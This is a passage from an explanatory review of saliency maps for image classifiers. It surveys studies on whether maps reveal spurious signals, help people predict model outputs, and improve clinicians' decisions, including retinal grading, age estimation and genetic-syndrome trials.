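| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The results in the "no signal, other classes" columns are the most surprising. These images did not contain the signal or belong to the class linked with it, and Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps of the 3D scenes that a person could use. The second classifier still identified nearly all of the spurious networks.

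At least for simple images, the maps of spurious and normal networks differ systematically, and not just because of random starting weights. The cause-for-concern measure had left this open. But the second classifier needed maps from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into spurious and normal, all with the same signal. A developer facing an unknown fault has no such collection. The classifier could also have used a consistent difference between the two groups other than reliance on the signal.

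Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three SSIM measures. In one of their tests, pure-noise maps scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of perfect maps. On the cause-for-concern measure, noise scored 0.996 and perfect maps 0.991. In the 2022 study, by contrast, two random images had a similarity of almost 0. An SSIM value therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a noise map from the same test.

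### Confirming a suspicion

Adebayo and colleagues think maps can still be useful when the signal is visible and the developer already suspects it. They advise mapping images that contain the signal, for the class it is thought to predict. A map of an X-ray without a tag, or for some other class, is a poor test of whether the model relies on the tag.

The size and shape of the signal also matter. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the positive training images. Using only images where adding or removing the signal changed the prediction, they measured how much of the signal was among the map's top 10 percent of pixels.

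Attri-Net, a network designed to produce maps as part of its own calculation, did best overall. SHAP did extremely well with the tags but struggled with the lines, probably because it rates whole segments of the image and a small tag fits inside one. The gradient-based methods, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, did poorly. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network had trained on images with the signal, so its score didn't indicate whether the network relied on the signal. The study didn't test Integrated Gradients, so it doesn't show how well that method would have done.

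Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, used Integrated Gradients to check whether debiasing a classifier had worked. They trained networks to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie or a hat. They drew a rectangle around the place where the necktie or hat usually appears, and measured how much of the map lay inside it before and after they tried to remove the bias.

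Methods that changed the network itself generally moved the highlights out of the rectangle. A method that changed only the score threshold for a "smiling" prediction left the maps unchanged, because they explain the score, which the threshold doesn't affect. Integrated Gradients and another attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, gave similar results. But the researchers knew in advance which feature to look for and where to find it.

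A developer who already suspects a particular feature can test for it more directly than with a map. For a watermark, Zhou and colleagues point out, the developer can compare the network's predictions for the same images with and without it. The spurious score measures reliance on a signal in this way. If pasting a tag onto 100 X-rays changes 90 predictions, the network relies on the tag, even if the map doesn't show it. If no predictions change, a bright tag on the map is probably a false alarm. A map can still help by suggesting what to test, but finding a fault that nobody suspected is harder.

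*Feature salience* (2026) questions the best-known example of a map exposing a model that relies on the wrong feature. In 2019, researchers noticed a photographer's watermark in the map of a network that recognised horses, then found that only the horse photographs had the watermark. This seemed convincing evidence that the map had revealed what the network had learned. But according to *Feature salience*, the maps depend on how much a feature stands out, not how useful it is for the task. A conspicuous watermark could therefore appear on a map even if it did not help the network recognise horses. Researchers could test whether the network relied on the watermark by pasting it onto photographs without horses.

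Zhou and colleagues also recommend that developers test the maps before relying on them. The developer plants a known signal in the training data, trains a network that must use it, and checks whether the maps mark it. Some of the results above suggest also testing a second network that ignores the signal, to see how often the maps mark it anyway. Maps that pass the test with a planted tag might still fail to reveal a blur.

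### Searching many images at once

Someone who looks at a few saliency maps can easily miss a signal that affects only some images, so several recent methods search for patterns across a whole dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises many saliency maps using segmentations, which divide each image into parts. In its tests, the method revealed spurious signals even when they occurred in only a small fraction of images.

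*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most such analyses look at one image at a time and don't use statistical tests. Its method divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions, and compares the rankings of three models across the dataset. A permutation test, which shuffles the data many times, shows whether the differences are larger than expected by chance.

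Fixed blocks work well for a tag that is always in the same corner. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that an audit can miss signals that move around, appear together with real features, or occur only in certain groups of images. It also tests whether the regions the maps identify matter, by intervening on them in the trained model and measuring the change in performance.

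These methods make a developer more likely to notice a recurring pattern, but they still depend on the individual maps. If the signal is a colour, a summary of a thousand maps may highlight the animal, as each map does. A person also has to recognise that a pattern is spurious. A hospital tag clearly has nothing to do with arthritis, but an unusual texture in a scan could be a fault in the scanner or an early sign of disease.

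## Can people predict a model better after studying its maps?

Tests with planted signals show whether a map reveals one particular fault. A broader test is whether people who have studied a model's maps can predict its output for new images. For example, someone who knows that a classifier calls any dog on snow a wolf can predict that it will mislabel a husky in the snow. People may find a model's maps convincing and still be unable to make such predictions.

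Researchers call this standard simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two forms. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input, such as a cat photograph without its watermark. The image studies below use forward simulation.

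The right answer in such a test is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) notes that a participant in a test with bird photographs can identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's incorrect label. A highly accurate classifier is therefore a poor choice for this kind of test. If it labels 95 percent of the photographs correctly, anyone who can name the animals will match it on those photographs without knowing how it works.

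### The utility score

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested Integrated Gradients and five other methods in this way. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their analysis covers the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and several attention checks. That left about 30 people for each method on each of three tasks:

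- In the husky and wolf task, the network had learned to tell the animals apart by the background, such as snow or grass.
- In the leaf task, the network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't easily distinguish by shape. It seemed to rely on fine details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- In the ImageNet task, a standard ResNet50 network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would do so.

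The network misclassified half of the huskies and wolves and half of the foxes that participants saw, so someone who just named the animal would have predicted the network's output correctly only half the time.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Some participants also saw a map with each study image, but nobody saw a map of a test image. Participants could look back at the study examples during the test, so their scores depended less on memory.

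Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test because a map can give away the answer. If a method put a bright dot on the left for "husky" and on the right for "wolf", participants who saw the dots during the test could score 100 percent without learning why the network chose either label. Hiding the maps also makes practical sense because anyone who can make a map of a new image has already run the network on it and can see its prediction.

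The utility score compares people who studied maps with people who studied the same kind of examples without them:

utility = accuracy after studying maps / accuracy after studying no maps

Colin and colleagues calculate this ratio after each round and combine the three results into one score, using the area under the curve. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. On huskies and wolves, people who had studied Integrated Gradients maps were right 71.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 percent for people who had seen no maps. This gives a score of 1.15, or about two more correct predictions over 21 test images.

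Any map might help a little by making people look at the images more carefully. To check for this, the researchers gave a control group maps that mark whatever stands out to the eye, without using the network. This control is especially useful for Integrated Gradients, because its maps can outline an object even when the network's weights are random.

### Gains on two tasks, none on the foxes

Colin and colleagues report the following utility scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over seeing no maps.

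| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (of the plain gradient) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Integrated Gradients gave a significant gain only on the leaves. The gain on huskies and wolves could be due to chance, because each group had so few people. The researchers tested only one version of the method, with a baseline of zeros and 80 steps, so the scores don't show how maps with another baseline would have done.

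Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the six methods because it was the only one with significant gains on two tasks, although Grad-CAM had the highest score on any single task. They suggest that the best method depends on the size of the features the network uses. Grad-CAM marks broad regions, which helps when the network uses a snowy background but not when it uses the veins of a leaf. The plain gradient marks fine detail, but its speckle makes large regions hard to recognise. This explanation fits the results for huskies and wolves, but most of the differences on the leaf task are too small to rank the methods.

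The control maps did not help much on any task, so the gains from the better methods probably came from information about the network. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weaker, because on the leaves task the control group did slightly better than the group without maps.

No method helped people predict the network's answers on the fox images. People who had studied Integrated Gradients maps were right 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for people who had seen no maps. Colin and colleagues call this the ImageNet task, but it covers only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose those two because the network often confused them.

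### Experiments with other kinds of maps

Three other experiments also found small gains, no gains or losses, but none of them used Integrated Gradients.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For each image, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half the participants also saw maps of those examples. The maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network to the pixels. As in the study by Colin and colleagues, participants did not see a map of the test image.

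Accuracy rose from 55.1 to 60.7 percent with the maps, a gain of less than one image out of 14. There was no control map, so some of this gain could come from closer attention. Both figures are below the 71 percent that someone would have scored by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 images.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. Across all groups, they predicted the network's result correctly for 79.4 percent of the images where it had found the animal, but only 36.7 percent of those where it had missed one. A map of a missed animal usually highlights very little, so it gives few clues about what went wrong.

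The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9 percent of the answers from those who had seen maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6 percent from those who hadn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that this focus could distract people from properties of the whole image, such as contrast, which a map can't attribute to particular pixels.

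*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested only images that the network had misclassified. Online workers saw an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and were asked which of five other labels the network had chosen. Some also saw five maps of the photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from ExtremalPerturb, which looks for a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the output.

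The maps made people worse at predicting the model. Accuracy fell from 81 to 73 percent in one experiment, and from 73 to 63 percent in a second, stricter one that used the same 200 photographs for two separate groups of workers. People could see the maps while they guessed, so any clue in the maps should have raised accuracy.

In the second experiment, accuracy fell most when the network had confused similar-looking objects or had apparently relied on the background. For similar-looking objects, it fell from 84 to 66 percent. The four wrong options were random labels, so workers could often find the answer by choosing the label that most resembled the picture. The maps may have distracted them from that resemblance. Seeing five maps at once may also have confused them, and the experiment can't show how any one map would have done alone.

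*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model that answers questions about pictures, such as "What color is the umbrella?" In one task, people predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and in the other, which of 1,000 listed answers it would give. They practised on 50 pictures and took a test on another 50.

When people saw the model's actual results during practice, their accuracy at predicting its exact answers rose from 21.3 to 51.1 percent. Their accuracy at predicting whether it would be right rose by about 13 percentage points. They learned, for instance, that the model was bad at counting. Adding Grad-CAM maps, maps of the model's built-in attention or bars showing its confidence made no significant difference. This was also true when people saw the explanations only during practice. When the researchers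 tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, including studies of assisted decisions as well as prediction. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55.3 percent found a benefit, 70.2 percent found no effect and 29.8 percent found harm. The percentages total more than 100 because many studies had mixed results. When the task was about the model, maps usually helped only when the model's prediction was wrong. Even then, the fox example and the experiments by Shen and Huang show that maps don't reliably help people understand errors.

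Only 14.7 percent of the studies in the review used Integrated Gradients, compared with 57.4 percent for Grad-CAM. Studies with people are hard to run at scale, so some researchers use language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanations. If a language model can guess the answer from the input alone, its accuracy is weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

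### Do more faithful maps help people more?

Perhaps the maps failed on the foxes because they did not reflect what the network relied on. Colin and colleagues checked this with the deletion test and two other automated measures of faithfulness, and the maps of the foxes did not score noticeably worse than the others. Across the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful to people.

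This is a good reason not to use deletion scores to choose maps for human readers. Faithfulness may still matter, though, because deletion scores are an uncertain measure of it. The methods also differ in how coarse, noisy or complicated their maps look, and any of these differences could hide an effect of faithfulness.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues removed these differences by constructing the maps themselves. They showed 200 people line graphs and asked them to predict whether an AI would label each graph A or B. There was no real AI. Every graph had random ups and downs, and its label depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly determined the label. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered only part of the correct stretch.

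Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then took a test on 20 more. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test, but they couldn't reveal the answer because the position of the stretch was unrelated to the label.

| Overlap between heatmap and correct stretch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Correct heatmaps, with 100 percent overlap, clearly helped more than heatmaps with 70 or 55 percent overlap, but the comparison with 85 percent overlap was inconclusive. A small improvement in faithfulness may therefore make little difference to people. This could also explain why Colin and colleagues found no benefit, if the methods they compared differed only slightly in faithfulness.

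Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, some scored highly, others stayed near 50 percent, and only 14 could describe the pattern that determined the label. Some people predicted the labels well but described the wrong pattern. The experiment used artificial graphs to keep people from relying on what they know about animals or objects, so the exact percentages may not apply to photographs.

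### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

Colin and colleagues also considered whether the fox maps failed because they were too complicated. They estimated each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on huskies and wolves, but complexity did not explain the failure on foxes.

Their preferred explanation is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, as with the network that relied on an animal's colour. A highlighted background is enough to show that a network relies on snow, but highlighted ears don't show which feature of the ears matters. This is a particular problem when the two classes look alike in the highlighted places.

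To test this idea, the researchers cut out the areas that each method ranked highest and used another network to measure how similar those areas looked in the two classes. Similarity was generally higher for the foxes than for the other tasks, and methods tended to be less useful when it was high. The researchers suggest that maps stop helping once similarity passes a certain level.

Integrated Gradients doesn't fit this pattern. The areas it highlighted had a higher similarity for the leaves (0.411) than for the foxes (0.388), yet its maps helped people with the leaves. High similarity may make a map harder to use, but it can't fully explain why the maps failed.

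One way to supply the missing information is to show people the visual concepts a network uses, such as a particular texture, along with maps of where they occur. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tests CRAFT, a method that does this, on the same three tasks and presents the results as evidence that CRAFT is useful. One group saw the concepts without the maps, which helps separate the effect of the concepts from that of the maps.

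### "Why husky?" or "why husky and not another breed?"

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose that people may also fail because they use a map to answer a question it was not made for. An ordinary map for "husky" explains only the husky score. A person may want to know why the network chose "husky" over another breed, but much of the evidence for a husky, such as fur and pointed ears, may also be evidence for a malamute.

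Suppose the baseline has a score of 0 for both breeds, and the attributions for the two raw scores are as follows:

| Region | Husky | Malamute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Eyes | 1 | -1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The husky map is brightest at the ears, although the ears support both breeds equally. The difference between the two breeds' scores comes entirely from the eyes. Someone who learned from the husky map to look at the ears would be no better at predicting which breed the network will choose.

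The developer can produce a map for the second question by applying Integrated Gradients to the husky score minus the malamute score, as Li and colleagues did with the top two classes for retinal images. Because the method is linear, the result equals the husky map minus the malamute map, as in the last column.

The level of detail can also cause a mismatch, because the features that distinguish a dog from a car are different from those that distinguish a husky from other dogs. To explain the broader distinction, Elisha and colleagues add up the scores of all the classes in a group, such as all dog breeds, and make a map for the total.

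The researchers tested these maps with automated measures. To compare two classes, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the predicted class towards the alternative. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, Integrated Gradients scored 13.5, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 25.1 for Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of them had developed. They attribute the low score of Integrated Gradients to its diffuse maps, which highlight many regions the classes share.

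This explanation could apply to the foxes, because Colin and colleagues made their maps from the raw score of a single class, while participants had to predict which of two similar foxes the network would choose. Elisha and colleagues report no experiment with people, so it is unclear whether difference maps would have helped. Even with a difference map that highlighted only the ears, people would still have to work out whether the network was responding to ear size, shape or colour.

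## Do people decide better when shown a map, or only trust the model more?

A doctor using a classifier can already see its output and has to decide whether to accept it. Studying a model's maps helps people predict its output only a little, if at all, but a map could still help with this decision. For example, it might show that the classifier reacted to a speck of dust on the lens. It could also simply make the classifier seem more trustworthy than it is.

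### What a fair test compares

A fair test of the map compares people who see the prediction and the map with people who see only the prediction. If doctors who see both do better than doctors who get no help, the prediction may account for the whole gain.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. In one, 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent alone to 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with the map as well. The prediction and map together added 6 points, but the map itself added only 0.8, which was not statistically significant. Because the neurosurgeons saw the map last, even this small gain could come from taking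 another look at the scan.

A gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that people used the map to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Doctors who see only the predictions accept 80 percent of the right ones and reject 40 percent of the wrong ones, so they make 64 + 8 = 72 correct diagnoses. A map that makes every prediction more convincing might raise acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by 10 points. The doctors would then make 72 + 6 = 78 correct diagnoses, even though they would catch only 6 of the model's errors instead of 8. If the model were right in only 50 cases, the same map would leave the total unchanged at 60.

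Researchers therefore need a model that makes enough mistakes, and need to look at its right and wrong predictions separately. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of osteoarthritis X-rays, used a model that was right on 35 of 50 images. A nearly perfect model would have given few chances to observe over-reliance (accepting wrong predictions), and the X-ray readers would probably have dismissed a very poor one.

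### Guessing ages with good and bad maps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomised trial with Integrated Gradients. They asked 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess ages from photographs of faces. Humans and networks both do this fairly well, but they often disagree. The researchers used equal numbers of photographs on which the network had done better and worse than earlier human guessers.

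One group guessed without help and another saw the network's prediction. Three more groups saw the prediction with one of these maps:

- The true map came from the network that made the prediction. It mostly highlighted the area around the eyes, lines on the face, and the nose and mouth.
- The flawed map came from another network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. It often highlighted the background as well as the face.
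- The random map consisted of blobs near the edge of the picture, which the researchers generated without using a network or the photograph.

All the predictions came from the same network, so these three groups differed only in the map.

| What people saw | Mean error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and true map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and flawed map | 8.5 |
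| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced people's error by 1.6 years. The three maps ranked in the order one would expect if better maps helped more, but no map differed significantly from the others or from the prediction alone. With about 83 people per group, the trial had a 93 percent chance of detecting a difference of one year. A benefit that large is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a benefit of 0.4 years.

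Another group saw no map, but the researchers presented the network as a cartoon robot called Pat, who "isn't perfect". This group's mean error was 8.0 years, the same as with the true map. The robot contained no information about how the network worked, so the true-map result is weak evidence that people learned anything from the map.

Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's predictions. Neither bad map significantly reduced trust, even for photographs where the prediction was poor. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The data are compatible with the true map moving guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the prediction, and with the random map moving them up to 1.48 years further away.

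The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how easy the maps were to understand and how reasonable they seemed. The averages were 5.37 for the true map, 5.05 for the flawed map and 4.71 for the random map. Even blobs that missed the face scored above the midpoint of 4. Because a single rating covered both questions, some people may have scored the blobs highly for being easy to read. Others noticed the problem, including one who wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces but went along with its predictions because the ages sounded mostly correct.

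The maps may have been less useful because they showed absolute attributions, which hid whether a feature had raised or lowered the predicted age. The trial doesn't show whether maps that made this distinction would have helped more.

### Grading eye disease

The inventors of Integrated Gradients illustrated the method with a single retinal photograph. Sayres, Taly (one of the inventors) and colleagues tested whether such maps help doctors in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019). Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes for severity of diabetic retinopathy on a five-level scale. The researchers compared the ophthalmologists' grades with reference grades that specialists had agreed on.

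The doctors worked under three conditions: with no help, with a bar chart of the model's scores for the five grades, and with both the scores and a heatmap. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with at least moderate disease whom the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom they cleared.

| | No help | Grades only | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
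| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

The grades raised sensitivity by 8.1 points, and adding the heatmap raised it by only 1.2 more. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity was 85.1 to 89.9 percent with grades only, which falls entirely within the interval of 84.9 to 92.5 percent for grades and heatmap together. Sayres and colleagues concluded that in most cases the heatmap brought no benefit beyond the grades.

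The heatmap may also have done some harm. When accuracy was measured as exact agreement on the five-level scale, grades plus heatmaps improved it for patients with the disease but reduced it for patients without the disease (P = 0.006). One possible reason is that software usually scales a heatmap to its own strongest values, so even a healthy retina gets bright spots, and a doctor may mistake a harmless mark for an early lesion.

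This matters in screening, where most patients are healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have at least moderate disease. If the averages in the table are right, adding the heatmap to the grades would lead doctors to find about one more of these patients and raise about five more false alarms among the other 900. Both differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect a net benefit.

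Both kinds of help made the doctors more confident, but also slower. Nale (2018), reporting on a talk Sayres gave about an earlier version of the study, put the delay at 10 to 30 seconds per image. Reading times fell as the experiment went on, most sharply with the heatmap, so practice might remove much of the delay. Accuracy on healthy eyes went down, so the higher confidence is not evidence that the heatmap helped.

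The grades also contained more information than a single prediction. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes a photograph that specialists had graded as moderate disease. Two of the three doctors who graded it without help saw no disease. The model also gave its highest score to "no disease" but gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw these scores chose the right grade. The bar chart of scores already showed that the case was uncertain, so a heatmap had less to add.

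### Similar pictures instead of heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 people online to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

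The researchers tried Integrated Gradients in a pilot study but dropped it because they judged its maps too noisy to be useful. In the main study they used Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, both of which Shen and Huang had also tested. A control map marked whatever object stood out, without using the classifier. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and the last third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

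| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy, everyday ImageNet classes | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the ImageNet photographs, people did best when shown similar images, and the heatmaps made little difference. In one example, the network labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. The similar images showed real lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. A heatmap often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so it gives a viewer little reason to reject the label.

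On dog breeds, people did significantly worse when shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or images similar to the photograph than when shown only the network's confidence. The harm came from the adversarial photographs, where explanations tended to make people accept the network's wrong label. The heatmaps marked a broad area of the dog's body, and the similar images often showed a breed that an amateur couldn't tell from the right one. On unaltered dog photographs, people shown similar images reached 82.9 percent accuracy, slightly better than the network's own 81.1 percent.

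Heatmaps looked more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues calculated accuracy for ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighting easy and hard ones by how often they occur. The network alone reached 80.8 percent, people who saw its confidence reached 84.8 percent, and people who saw heatmaps scored 6 to 8 points higher than the network alone. But that range includes people who saw the control map, so at least part of the gain came from pointing out the object, which requires no information about the classifier.

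### When the prediction is wrong

A map would be most valuable if it helped people reject wrong predictions. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. They asked 31 medical geneticists which of five genetic syndromes, if any, each of 18 faces showed, and chose the images so that the model was wrong on six. The geneticists first diagnosed each face without help. They then saw it again with the model's prediction, and 13 of them, chosen at random, also saw a DeepLIFT map and a summary of how relevant the eyes, nose and mouth had been.

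| Change after seeing the model's output | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, model wrong | -21.3 points | -20.5 points |
| Confidence, model right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, model wrong | -0.06 | -0.15 |

The doctors rated their confidence on a five-point scale. With the maps, their confidence rose more when the model was right and fell more when it was wrong than it did without them, as one would want. But wrong predictions harmed their diagnoses about as much with the maps as without them. The groups were too small to establish that maps have no effect.

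Radiologists can be just as easy to mislead. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), 92 radiologists assessed mammograms with AI suggestions. They were right 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, and wrong 72 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those who had heatmaps looked at them often, frequently before the suggestion, but the size of their errors did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Ud Din and colleagues point out that people had designed these heatmaps by hand, so the result concerns heatmaps as a form of display, and a more accurate attribution method might not have changed it.

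The review by Ud Din and colleagues found stronger evidence that explanations raise clinicians' trust than that they protect against wrong predictions. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect against wrong predictions. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, and the others had null or mixed results. The two designs that helped, neither of which was an ordinary heatmap, made doctors compare alternatives. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases.

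There are two reasons for some caution about these counts. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because so few clinicians took part. They also list the study of faces among those with favourable views of saliency maps, but Sümer and colleagues, who ran it, report that users liked the predictions and were sceptical of the maps.

### Why do maps add so little?

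One explanation is that people receive too little instruction. Participants in the age trial got only a short guide, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that extensive training might have changed the result. A further experiment in the trial supports this idea. The researchers examined 200 maps by hand to find which parts of the face they highlighted most, then told another group to look at the eyes and at lines on the face. This group saw example maps beforehand but no predictions. After adjustment for differences between people and images, its error fell by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the predictions. Showing people a separate map for each photograph, without predictions or this advice, had only small effects that were not statistically significant.

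So the maps did contain useful information, but people benefited when someone had put it into words. Knowing the method doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 researchers who knew these kinds of explanation well. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 percent of the time, and the six who used similar images 76.7 percent. The groups were tiny, and no group saw only the model's confidence, so we can't tell from this test whether Grad-CAM helped these experts.

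The prediction itself probably explains more of why the effects were small. In the age trial, the network alone had a mean error of 8.5 years, and people who saw its predictions had a mean error of 8.4 years. To do much better than the network, they would have had to recognise its mistakes, which the maps didn't reliably reveal. Among the 75 most accurate guessers, about half either started from the prediction or used it to adjust their own first guess. Only 9 percent said they accepted the prediction if it seemed reasonable and otherwise relied on their own judgement.

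People may also mistake a plausible map for a faithful one. Even a faithful map is not enough reason to accept a prediction, because when a model mistakes a harmless lesion for cancer, the map can still correctly mark that lesion.

The flawed map in the age trial came from a different network than the prediction beside it, so it tests whether people notice an unfaithful map. They rated it only 0.32 points lower than the true map. Ratings of how convincing a map looks, like those students gave to smoothed maps, can't reveal this kind of mismatch. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's explanations.

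An implausible map can mislead people in the opposite direction, by leading them to reject a correct prediction. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that a model correctly identified as malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of a benign tumour, while one senior reader changed to the correct diagnosis. This is a single case, which the researchers selected because it was controversial, but it shows that distrusting a map can do as much harm as trusting one.

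Maps also don't always increase trust. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps for a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were too broad or in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. The poor maps were a good reason to reject the explanations, but they don't show how accurate the diagnoses were.

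A map can also be hard to use because the model relies on different evidence than doctors do. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2023), the heatmaps mainly marked the border between a breast tumour and the surrounding tissue, while radiologists concentrated on features of the tumour itself. The heatmap alone did not improve accuracy, and the radiologists considered it the least useful form of help. Showing the model's certainty alongside the heatmap raised accuracy by 2.8 percent. Only four readers took part, but the result fits the retinal trial, where the model's scores were more useful than the map.

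### Expertise and the task

Expertise affects how much people gain from a model's help. According to Medical Xpress' *Google research shows how AI can make ophthalmologists more effective* (2019), general ophthalmologists in the retinal trial were less accurate than the model when working alone, but matched it when they had its help. Retina specialists were already about as accurate as the model and outperformed it with help, presumably because they could add knowledge that the model lacked. This comparison covers help in general, so it doesn't show that specialists gained more from the heatmaps.

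The difference between everyday objects and dog breeds suggests the same thing. Most people can check whether a picture shows a parrot, but few can check whether it shows a particular breed of mountain dog. In the study of genetic syndromes, doctors who saw only predictions and doctors who also saw maps both improved by about 14 points on faces with obvious features. On faces with subtle features, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with predictions alone and by 8.3 points with maps. Results varied widely within each group, so the extra loss with maps may be due to chance, but there was no sign that maps helped with the subtle faces, where the doctors most needed help.

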